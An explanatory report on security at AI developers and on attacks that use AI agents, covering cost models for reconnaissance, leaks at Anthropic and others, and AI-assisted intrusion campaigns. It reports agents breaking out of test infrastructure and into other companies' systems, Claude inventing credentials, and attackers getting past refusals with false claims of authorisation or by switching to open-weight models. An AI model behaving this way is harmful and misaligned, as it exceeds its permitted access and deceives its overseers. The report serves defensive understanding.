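# How AI developers secure themselves against attackers who use AI models

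## What AI developers have to protect, and who might attack them with AI models

Frontier developers are companies that build some of the most capable AI models in the world. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like other software companies, they have to protect trade secrets and customers' data from intruders. Unlike most of those companies, they sell products that can help the intruders. If a model can find mistakes in unfamiliar code, anyone with an account can use it to look for them, including in code that belongs to the model's developer.

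Much of this help comes from agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers use training, filters and account monitoring as safeguards to try to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks. The filters and monitoring work only while the developer itself runs the model.

### What an intruder could take

A developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief with the weights can run or adapt the model immediately, without doing any research. This is one reason developers sell access to their models rather than copies. Customers send requests over a programming interface while the model stays on the developer's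 machines. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI defended this arrangement as a way to keep weights and source code under control.

Developers also have to protect their training methods and the code that implements them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole that technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. The RAND team therefore consider some methods more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. A thief without computing power, data and engineers could make little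 use of a stolen method, but could still sell it. Weights are therefore the most valuable target for an attacker who wants to use a model soon, but perhaps not for a state or a rival company with its own data centres.

An attacker can benefit from using an unreleased model without obtaining its weights. Developers test a model for weeks or months before they sell it, and they sometimes restrict a finished model to a few customers. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, anyone who gets early access may find them before the people who would repair them.

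Customer data matters most to the customers, who paste contracts, source code and private worries into chatbots. A developer can fail to protect this data even if nobody steals it. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reported that ChatGPT's Mac app had been storing conversations as plain text, which any hacker who reached the files could read. OpenAI encrypted the conversations after an engineer publicly pointed out the flaw. The last asset is the developer's plans, including release dates, research directions and failed experiments. Plans go out of date quickly, but a competitor could save months by knowing which ideas did not work.

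### Core and peripheral systems

A developer can keep its weights on a limited number of closely guarded servers, but it cannot confine its methods this way. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads all at once, and some of the most important are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The distinction between core and peripheral systems matters for almost every incident in this field. Core systems hold the weights. Peripheral systems do not, but the developer owns or trusts them: a website, a staff forum, a storage bucket (a folder rented from a cloud provider), a supplier's account, or an evaluation environment (a closed computer system in which the developer tests what a model can do). Because "peripheral" describes distance from the weights rather than importance, it also covers a code repository without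 weights, even though that repository may hold the second most valuable thing the company has.

The attack surface is all the points at which an outsider could try to get in. Peripheral systems make up a large part of it, and an attacker may want one for its contents or for the access it gives to other systems. An attacker may find a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves a user's identity, in one system and use it to enter another. Attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, which is searching for information about a target before trying to break in. They often find an exposure, which is information that anyone can access. In a breach, by contrast, someone gains access by getting past a control that should have stopped them.

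In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The breach became public on 4 July 2024 in a New York Times story, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. OpenAI also said that the hacker had not obtained source code or customer data, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. The stolen material included details about the design of the company's technology, but how much a competitor could have learned from it is not public. Most of the account comes from two people who spoke to the Times anonymously.

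OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, and Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* adds that the board was told too. The executives didn't tell the public or the FBI. Their reasons, according to The Star, were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and that the culprit seemed to be a private person whom nothing they knew of linked to another country's government. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, argued in a memo to the board that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. Aschenbrenner calls the dismissal politically motivated, but the company denies any link with the memo.

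In fairness to the executives, few people in 2023 or 2024 thought that a stolen model would do much damage. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. But that argument is about models, and the hacker had taken notes on how to build them. If the RAND team are right that a good method stays useful across generations of models, the value of those notes depended less on what ChatGPT could do in 2023 than on what their holder might train later. The absence of stolen customer data weighed heavily in the decision to stay silent, but it did not affect the value of the notes.

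### Who attacks, what they want and what they can do

OpenAI's executives and Aschenbrenner disagreed largely about whom to worry about. The executives had one hacker in mind, probably acting alone, while Aschenbrenner was thinking of the next intruder, who might work for a government. Security specialists try to settle such matters in advance with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what they can do.

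The usual reference on who might attack AI developers is RAND's 2024 report on model weights, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues grade attackers by what they call operational capacity. The grades range from opportunistic criminals after money to state operations with very large resources, according to the summary in *Securing AI Model Weights* by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which rate a developer's defences by how strong an attacker they can stop.

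Attackers' goals vary more than the grades suggest. An extortionist looks for customer data or anything embarrassing. A rival company would want methods. A government might want the weights, the methods and the names of the people who understand them. Some intruders only want to play with a model that nobody else has, and others are researchers who look for flaws and report them in the hope of a reward. The value of the same forum thread could therefore range from nothing to years of work, depending on the attacker.

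AI models chiefly affect the third question. An agent can do hours of technical work for a person who has neither the skill nor the staff to do it, so a low-grade attacker may manage some of what used to take a team. Attackers can also learn secrets without AI, for example by listening to a careless conversation at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, mostly around a workshop in May 2025, who rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every grade of attacker. AI therefore shouldn't be taken to be the main route in, though these ratings are yes-or-no judgements from a small group, not a count of incidents.

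### Attacks with the developer's own model

Strictly defined, an attack on a developer with its own model is an attempt to get into the developer's systems without permission, in which one of its models does a substantial part of the work. Four kinds of cases show what this definition covers.

An outsider could open a ChatGPT account and use it to attack OpenAI's own websites. The account gives the attacker cheap, skilled help but, at this stage, no secrets. OpenAI may also see the attack, since it holds the logs of the conversation, and it can close the account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company identified and banned a cluster of accounts whose Korean-language operators wanted help with malware and phishing. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, so the example shows what a developer can detect, but not that anyone was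 targeting OpenAI. It also gives no information about the accounts that OpenAI missed. When a developer is itself the target, it has the advantage of knowing the names of its own systems and could search its logs for them.

If the outsider uses a rival's model instead, the strict definition no longer applies, although the damage may be identical. For example, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. The victim of such an attack has only the traces on its own servers. The competitor has the prompts in its logs, and only it can ban the attacker's account. Each developer's safety therefore depends partly on how well the others watch their customers. An attacker can also use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download,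 and run it on private machines, where no developer can see logs or ban an account.

The wider category of AI-assisted attacks on developers is therefore more useful in practice. Whose model the attacker used still matters, because it determines who could have noticed the attack.

Unauthorised access to a restricted model is harder to classify. It breaches the developer's controls, but it becomes an attack with the developer's own model only if the intruders then use the model against the company. In April 2026 a small group used a supplier's environment to gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic kept closely restricted. The group gained a tool that the public could not buy, but did not use it for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. In principle, a developer should be able to see much of what such intruders do and cut off their access,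 because requests to the model still pass through systems that it or its supplier controls. Yet the group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release and still had access when the story came out. An intruder who uses a contractor's permissions can look much like a contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. This leaves the same gap as the reassurance that OpenAI's staff received in 2023, because the restricted model was itself the valuable asset.

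The last kind of case has no human attacker. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents found and exploited a weakness in the infrastructure that supported the company's own testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). This meets the strict definition, because a developer's models got into the developer's systems without permission. But it fits the threat model badly, because nobody attacked in the ordinary sense or stood to gain, and the nearest thing to a motive was the task OpenAI had set. When the agents get into someone else's systems, the case doesn't meet the definition either, because the developer is the source of the intrusion and not its target. For example, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during testing, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

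AI developers own their models and can log every step their agents take, but so far they have done poorly at noticing in time what those agents are doing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. Victims have missed attacks too. According to PBS, Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests, and two of them told Anthropic that they had not detected it.

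### What these attacks are not

An attack on an AI developer may lead to the theft of model weights, whether or not the attacker uses AI. None of the incidents described here is known to have ended that way. A successful theft would also change the situation for everyone else, because the thief could run the model without an account that the developer could close, much as with an open-weight model.

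Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone who wants to copy a model sends it a large number of questions, often through ordinary paid accounts, and collects the answers. This may break the terms of service and may seriously harm the developer, but it doesn't require breaking in or stealing the weights. Developers can detect it by monitoring how accounts use the model, but better server security would not prevent it.

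Tricking a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions, often called jailbreaking, gets past a safeguard on the model's behaviour without entering any of the developer's systems. Someone trying to break into those systems may also try jailbreaking if a model refuses to help. But they may not need to, because much of reconnaissance consists of reading public pages and sorting their contents, which a model is unlikely to refuse.

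## How AI changes reconnaissance

An attacker can learn about a company by reading public material such as web pages, job adverts, published code and staff profiles. The attacker can also probe the company's systems by sending them requests and seeing how they respond. The company can rarely detect the reading, because it looks like ordinary browsing and much of the material is on other people's websites. Probing leaves entries in the company's logs, but someone still has to look at them.

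Before AI agents, attackers used software for most of the probing but did most of the reading themselves. A conventional scanner sends the same few requests to a very large number of addresses and records which replies match a list of patterns. An AI agent can interpret text that a scanner can't, such as a job advert, and use what it reads to decide what to probe next.

Much of what attackers gain from using AI for reconnaissance comes from connecting scattered public facts. A job advert may name the software that a team uses, an engineer may mention the team's project in a talk, and an old help page may contain the name of a test site. A person who read all of this in one afternoon might make the connection, but for most companies no attacker ever took the time. An AI agent can do this reading for every company in an industry and repeat it the following week.

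Agents also work without rest. In autumn 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, said that the agent software attackers were using had several advantages over people working without it: it was quicker, searched exhaustively, learned from its failures immediately and cost little to run against many targets (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

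### What a check costs

Attackers have limited time and money, so they don't check everything. A simple model shows where they would stop. Let p be the chance that an asset (a website, say, or a storage bucket) is exposed, v the value of that exposure to the attacker, and c the cost of one check. Checking pays, on average, when

p × v > c

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that one asset in 200 is exposed and that checking each asset takes $5 worth of a person's time. An attacker then spends an average of $1,000 on 200 checks to find each exposure, so the search pays only if an exposure is worth more than that. If an AI agent does each check for $0.50, the same search costs $100.

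The relevant assets are those worth between $100 and $1,000 to an attacker. They might include a forgotten test site, a bucket of old logs or a supplier's account with few permissions. The agent has made these assets worth looking at without making them less secure. A dull system can also be worth more than it appears if it contains a credential.

A careful developer can respond by making exposures rarer. If it cuts p tenfold, to 0.05%, it exactly cancels the tenfold fall in the cost of a check:

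| Chance that an asset is exposed | Cost of a check | A check pays if an exposure is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5.00 (person) | $1,000 |
| 0.5% | $0.50 (agent) | $100 |
| 0.05% | $0.50 (agent) | $1,000 |

This comparison looks even because it considers one asset at a time, but a large company has thousands. If a developer has 2,000 assets and each has a 99.95% chance of being closed, the chance that all of them are closed is 0.9995^2,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one is exposed, and an attacker may need only one. Checking all 2,000 would cost the attacker $1,000. Before the clean-up, that would have found about ten exposures; now it finds one on average.

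To bring the 63% down to 5% by care alone, the developer would have to reduce each asset's chance of exposure to about 1 in 39,000. It could get the same result by keeping p at 0.05% and cutting the number of assets to about 100. Neither is easy, but a company can at least count how many assets it has switched off. (It can also run the attacker's checks on itself, at the attacker's prices.)

The 63% figure depends on exposures being independent, but in practice they cluster, because one careless team or bad template can leave dozens of systems open in the same way. Clustering makes it less likely that a company has any exposure, but more damaging when it does. If all 2,000 assets copy a single configuration, the chance of any exposure is only 0.05%, but an exposure opens all of them at once. A real company falls somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

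### What attackers have done with agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

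The operators chose the targets. Claude then did the reconnaissance almost alone, working on several targets at once and cataloguing hundreds of services. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and later decided which stolen credentials to use and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source security programs. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

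Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations a second, faster than anyone can type. But Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so the true share was lower if the group also worked by hand or with other models.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to verify its results, and the cost model should include their time in c. Suppose one in twenty of the agent's checks raises a false alarm, which takes $5 of a person's time to dismiss. The average check then costs $0.75 instead of $0.50, and the threshold rises from $100 to $150. If half of all checks raise false alarms, the threshold rises to $600 and the agent loses most of its advantage.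 An agent's accuracy can therefore matter as much to an attacker as its price.

A second campaign, between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, hit nine Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered the attacker's materials. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* cites Gambit's finding that the attacker typed 1,088 prompts, which Claude Code turned into 5,317 commands on the victims' machines, about five per prompt. Gambit attributes roughly 75% of the remote commands to Claude.

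The same attacker used a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to read data from 305 internal servers. A custom program passed the data to the model, which produced 2,597 reports on what the servers held. This happened after the break-in, but it is the same work as reconnaissance done beforehand, and it used to take a team. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private records*, the haul included 195 million identities and tax records. That is more than the population of Mexico, so it can't be a count of living residents.

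Claude questioned some of the requests and refused others, but Gambit's researchers found that it took only 40 minutes to get past its safeguards. Most of the detail in this case comes from Gambit, which had a reason to want publicity, having announced $61 million of funding shortly before it published the story. Accounts differ on whether the attacker was one person or a group of up to four, and the Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack by March 2026. Anthropic's response supports the core of Gambit's account. A spokesperson said that the company had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

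Unlike the previous two campaigns, a third case shows how much skill the attacker had, because researchers obtained the attacker's logs. The attacker had copied Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, onto someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working folder and gave it to researchers at OALABS. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions and the breach of at least 14 companies.

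Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker's prompts were often as vague as "recon this", and Claude worked out the rest. Across the sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. Most came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, not during the search for a way in. The researchers found no sign that the attacker made money from it.

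The attacker probably wasn't paying for Claude. The copy came from a software developer whose machine the attacker had broken into, and judging from the logs, both of them kept using it. For someone with a stolen account, c includes almost no money, only the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught.

Attackers' skill still matters. Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, studied a larger collection of attackers' prompt logs and published its findings in August 2026. Novices could build malicious tools that worked up to a point, but they struggled to repair or improve them. Skilled users got far more out of the same models. Like the OALABS logs, these probably leave out the most careful users, because researchers can read the logs only when an attacker makes a mistake.

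Talos also found that safeguards gave little protection. In most cases the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When a model refused one attacker, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which complied. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) covers a similar switch, which Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented in July 2026. The attacker tried Claude Code and Codex first but used them only for side tasks. An agent built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, then went from reconnaissance to attack after a single command. The refusals limited what the attacker did with Claude Code and Codex, but they also pushed the attacker towards a model that can run outside its developer's monitoring.

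Anthropic didn't name the technology companies targeted in the 2025 campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether an AI developer was among them. The Mexican targets were public bodies. Better evidence that an agent can help someone get into a frontier developer's systems comes from a friendly attack in which Hacktron AI researchers used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's account.

### What tests have measured

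Tests can measure an agent's success rate. A count of breached companies isn't enough, because it omits the companies the agent examined and gave up on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs such tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks built for practice attacks. The tests measure whole intrusions rather than reconnaissance alone, but an agent that can't find a route in will fail them.

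In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than most test networks do.

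Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, the first time the institute used it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. The researchers gave the models only an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

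The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. But the range was harder than a real network in that it had no forgotten old systems and no staff to make mistakes. It also had no cloud services. Much of a developer's periphery consists of websites and rented storage, so the result is only weak evidence of how an agent would perform there.

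Irregular had reached a more cautious verdict on one of the same models in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also calls its range hardened, yet GPT-6 Astra got through it. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and the head start in AISI's range may explain part of the difference in results.

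Irregular's scores are more useful to defenders when broken down by skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its 52% at evading detection was barely above the older model's 51%.

### Whether obscurity still protects low-value systems

Companies have long left minor systems lightly defended because they assumed that nobody would look for them, a practice that security specialists criticize as "security through obscurity". Under the cost model, that assumption appears to be failing. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar argument when launching the agency's annual report in November 2026. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale, although AI has not created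 new ways to attack.

One objection is that attackers automated scanning long before they had AI, so obscurity never gave much protection. A scan that began on 28 December 2025 supports this. Over eleven days, its operator used two internet addresses to open 80,469 sessions with servers monitored by GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, and requested more than 73 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. According to GreyNoise's account, quoted in *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, the operator was looking for misconfigured servers that would let outsiders use a company's paid access to those models. The same addresses had previously been used to exploit known software flaws, and GreyNoise concluded that the operator was building a list of targets.

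That is about five sessions a minute, which a simple script could manage, and nothing in the account suggests an AI model was involved. Even when attackers use AI, a conventional scanner may still do the searching. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes a 2026 operation in which AI agents helped run and improve a scanner for a flaw that already had a patch.

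Obscurity offered little protection against weaknesses that look the same everywhere, and AI hasn't changed that very much. It did protect weaknesses that scanners don't check for and that somebody had to read and think about to recognise, such as a password in the middle of a long document or a test site named only in an old talk. AI agents threaten this kind of obscurity. AI developers have probably relied on it more than most companies, because they tend to have their own unusual software and many small projects.

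When Horne spoke, officials had seen a surge in the flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Some of them caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). The agency didn't publish a count with the warning, so it's hard to say how much the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them has closed.

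In a breach, an attacker who finds a weakness must still exploit it, and that extra step protects the defender. An exposure lacks this protection because anyone who finds an open storage bucket can read it. The NCSC's example was a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but that an attacker can now find in minutes and use without special skill.

The rest of the NCSC's November assessment is the strongest evidence against alarm. According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker didn't already have. Their activity was easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes, and Gambit's view that patching and changing credentials would have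 limited the damage in Mexico.

The assessment gives sound advice, but it is less convincing as reassurance. An agency mostly hears about attacks that somebody noticed, so its sample probably contains too many noisy ones. Noise helps only if defenders are monitoring for it, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked during tests had detected nothing. Good practice also has to hold on every asset at once. In the cost model, the developer that had already made exposures ten times rarer still had a 63% chance of at least one.

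The finding that the attacks were not novel may also soon be out of date. It covers what criminals were doing in the autumn, largely with cheap open-weight models and illegally resold access. A week later, the NCSC called the Zero Energy result, in which the two OpenAI models had devised their own techniques, "a significant step up in cyber capability". It cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

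The NCSC advised organisations to deal first with their internet-facing systems, by disconnecting any that don't need to be online and patching the rest within hours instead of days. Disconnecting systems suits a developer that has many of them online, because it works even if nobody knows which one is exposed. If the developer with 2,000 assets disconnected half of them at random, the chance of at least one exposure would fall from 63% to 39%.

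## Website content, software packages and cloud storage

Companies write most announcements well before publishing them, and many keep the drafts in the same system as the finished pages. If that system sends any file to anyone who requests it, a draft becomes public when an employee saves it, even though no page links to it, and outsiders can read it without breaching the system.

Default settings cause many leaks. A content management system, the software that stores a website's text and images, may treat every upload as public unless an employee changes the setting. If the employee forgets, a document leaks while the website looks normal. A private default is safer because forgetting to change it only keeps a page from appearing, which colleagues soon notice. Cloud storage buckets carry a similar risk, and one wrong setting there can expose millions of files.

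Software companies can also leak source code through their products. Programmers often convert their readable source code into a compact form before sending it to customers. If a release also contains the original files, everyone who installs it receives them. The company can withdraw the release, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Even a careful developer depends on its partners to keep a new model secret. A cloud provider that plans to resell the model has to add its name to menus and price lists before the launch. If the provider adds the name too early, its customers learn that the model exists, and the developer can only ask the provider to remove the name.

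### The draft that announced Claude Mythos

In March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog available without a login to anyone who knew how to request them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted the files after Fortune asked him to review the material. He and Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, had each found the documents separately.

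The publishing system made every upload public unless someone marked it private, which Anthropic appears to have forgotten to do for some files. Many were discarded images, banners and logos. One was a draft blog post, with a publication date, that announced a model called Claude Mythos.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic's draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of models that could exploit weaknesses much faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own code. Leaving the draft in an open store exposed this release strategy.

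Another file described a two-day retreat at a country-house hotel in England, where the heads of European companies could try unreleased Claude capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, planned to attend. The title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

Fortune told Anthropic about the files on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed public access to the store that day. It confirmed that it was testing a new model and blamed human error in configuring an external publishing tool. Anthropic also said that its AI tools were not involved in the mistake, and that the material did not involve core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Nothing in the files that Nolan described contradicts this. But Anthropic called the material early drafts of content it was considering for publication, which describes the blog post better than the file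 about parental leave.

After the first repair, outsiders could still read old versions of documents, including the deleted draft. A blogger discovered this while checking whether the leak was real. According to iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, the blogger emailed Anthropic at 10 pm on 26 March, got a reply nine minutes later and found the problem fixed the next morning.

Anthropic responded quickly, but it had learned of the problem from a journalist. The blogger also found that the company had created and last edited the draft on 13 March, so it may have been open for 13 days. An attacker who checks a site every 90 days, starting on a random day, has about a 14% chance (13/90) of catching a 13-day exposure. One who checks weekly, or at least every 13 days, is certain to catch it. When checks cost less, an attacker can look more often and in more places. Anthropic could also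 have found the draft by checking its own site weekly.

### The source code of Claude Code

On 31 March, five days after the Mythos story, outsiders discovered that a release of Claude Code contained the tool's original source code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Security researcher Chaofan Shou pointed out the leak on X early that morning, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Leak Leaves Anthropic Fighting to Protect Its Edge*.

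The leak exposed the "harness", the software around the model that directs its use of other tools and limits its behaviour, but not the model weights. Competitors could study the harness to improve their own products. Attackers could use it too, as Melissa Bischoping of the security firm Tanium explained in The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026). They could have worked out much of it by taking apart the finished product, but the leak made that far easier and might help them find ways around the tool's protections. Paz was more concerned about what the code revealed about Anthropic's internal systems. This leak was probably more damaging than the leak of the blog drafts, because the code contained working methods rather than just plans.

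Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the release process included a few manual steps and the team had got one wrong. The company has since automated more of the process. Paz thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards to save time, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards were in use but failed to prevent the release of half a million lines of code. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

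Anthropic said its AI tools were not at fault in the case of the website drafts, but for Claude Code it mentioned only human error. Futurism's *Agent Leak* noted that it was still unclear whether an AI agent was involved. Cherny's explanation suggests that a person made the mistake, though it doesn't rule out an agent elsewhere in the process.

Nobody is known to have used AI to find either leak. The published accounts of Paz's, Pauwels's and Shou's discoveries do not mention AI tools. Nolan argues that coding agents make this kind of material much easier to find, because they can crawl public files and spot naming patterns that a person might miss. The blogger's follow-up supports this a little. The blogger asked Claude to test whether outsiders could read the website's stored content, and Claude retrieved it. But by then the leak was in the news and the blogger already suspected the publishing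 system.

### Exposures at other AI companies

Other AI companies have exposed more sensitive material. In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to DeepSeek. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Outsiders had full control over the database's contents, so they might have been able to change the records as well as read them. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz got in touch.

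Wiz found the database within minutes, using simple methods. An AI agent could have saved little time on that one target, but it could repeat the search across many companies. Wiz began looking because DeepSeek was in the news, which shows that an AI company can become a target faster than it can improve its security.

Large, experienced companies make these mistakes too. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers meant to share training data for image recognition, but their link also gave access to 38 terabytes of other material. According to Fortune (2023), that material included passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

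The size of an exposure is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an open cloud storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives its customers access to models from several developers. It held 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the volume. More than 144,000 chat logs took up little space, but some contained home addresses and dates of birth. Chat & Ask AI, a popular chatbot app, left hundreds of millions of private messages exposed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*.

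302.ai offers models developed by other companies. The exposed bucket contained conversations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but the exposure was not evidence of a breach at any of them. A developer can't protect the copy of a conversation that an intermediary keeps.

Customers sometimes publish material themselves without realising it. Cox (2026) reported in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* that in July 2026 strangers could find users' Claude chats through Google, along with meeting notes and a dashboard that someone had apparently made to analyse medical bills. In November, researchers found more than 35,000 apps that anyone could open without signing in, made with Grok Build, a tool from Elon Musk's AI company. Some of the exposed information was linked to the company itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon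 Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026).

### Credentials in public code

These cases came to light one at a time, so they don't show how common exposures are. A survey by Wiz gives a better idea of how often programmers leave credentials in code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) describes how Wiz researchers Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except the few that were not on GitHub.

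Wiz verified leaked credentials at about 65% of the companies. One of them had no public repositories, but the researchers had also searched the personal accounts of employees and contributors, which a company's own scans may miss. Almost half of the researchers' warnings failed to reach the company or got no answer, according to Wiz's *Exposure Report*.

At one company, which Wiz did not name, a single leaked credential gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other keys exposed the training data for many of those models. A mistake in a peripheral system thus exposed the assets that a developer most wants to protect. The survey can't show how often this happens at frontier developers, because most companies on the list are not frontier developers, Google is too large and too public to qualify, and Wiz identified only a few of the companies with leaks. Wiz also sells security products,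 which gives it a reason to publicise bad news, although it did report that one company with 60 public repositories had no leak.

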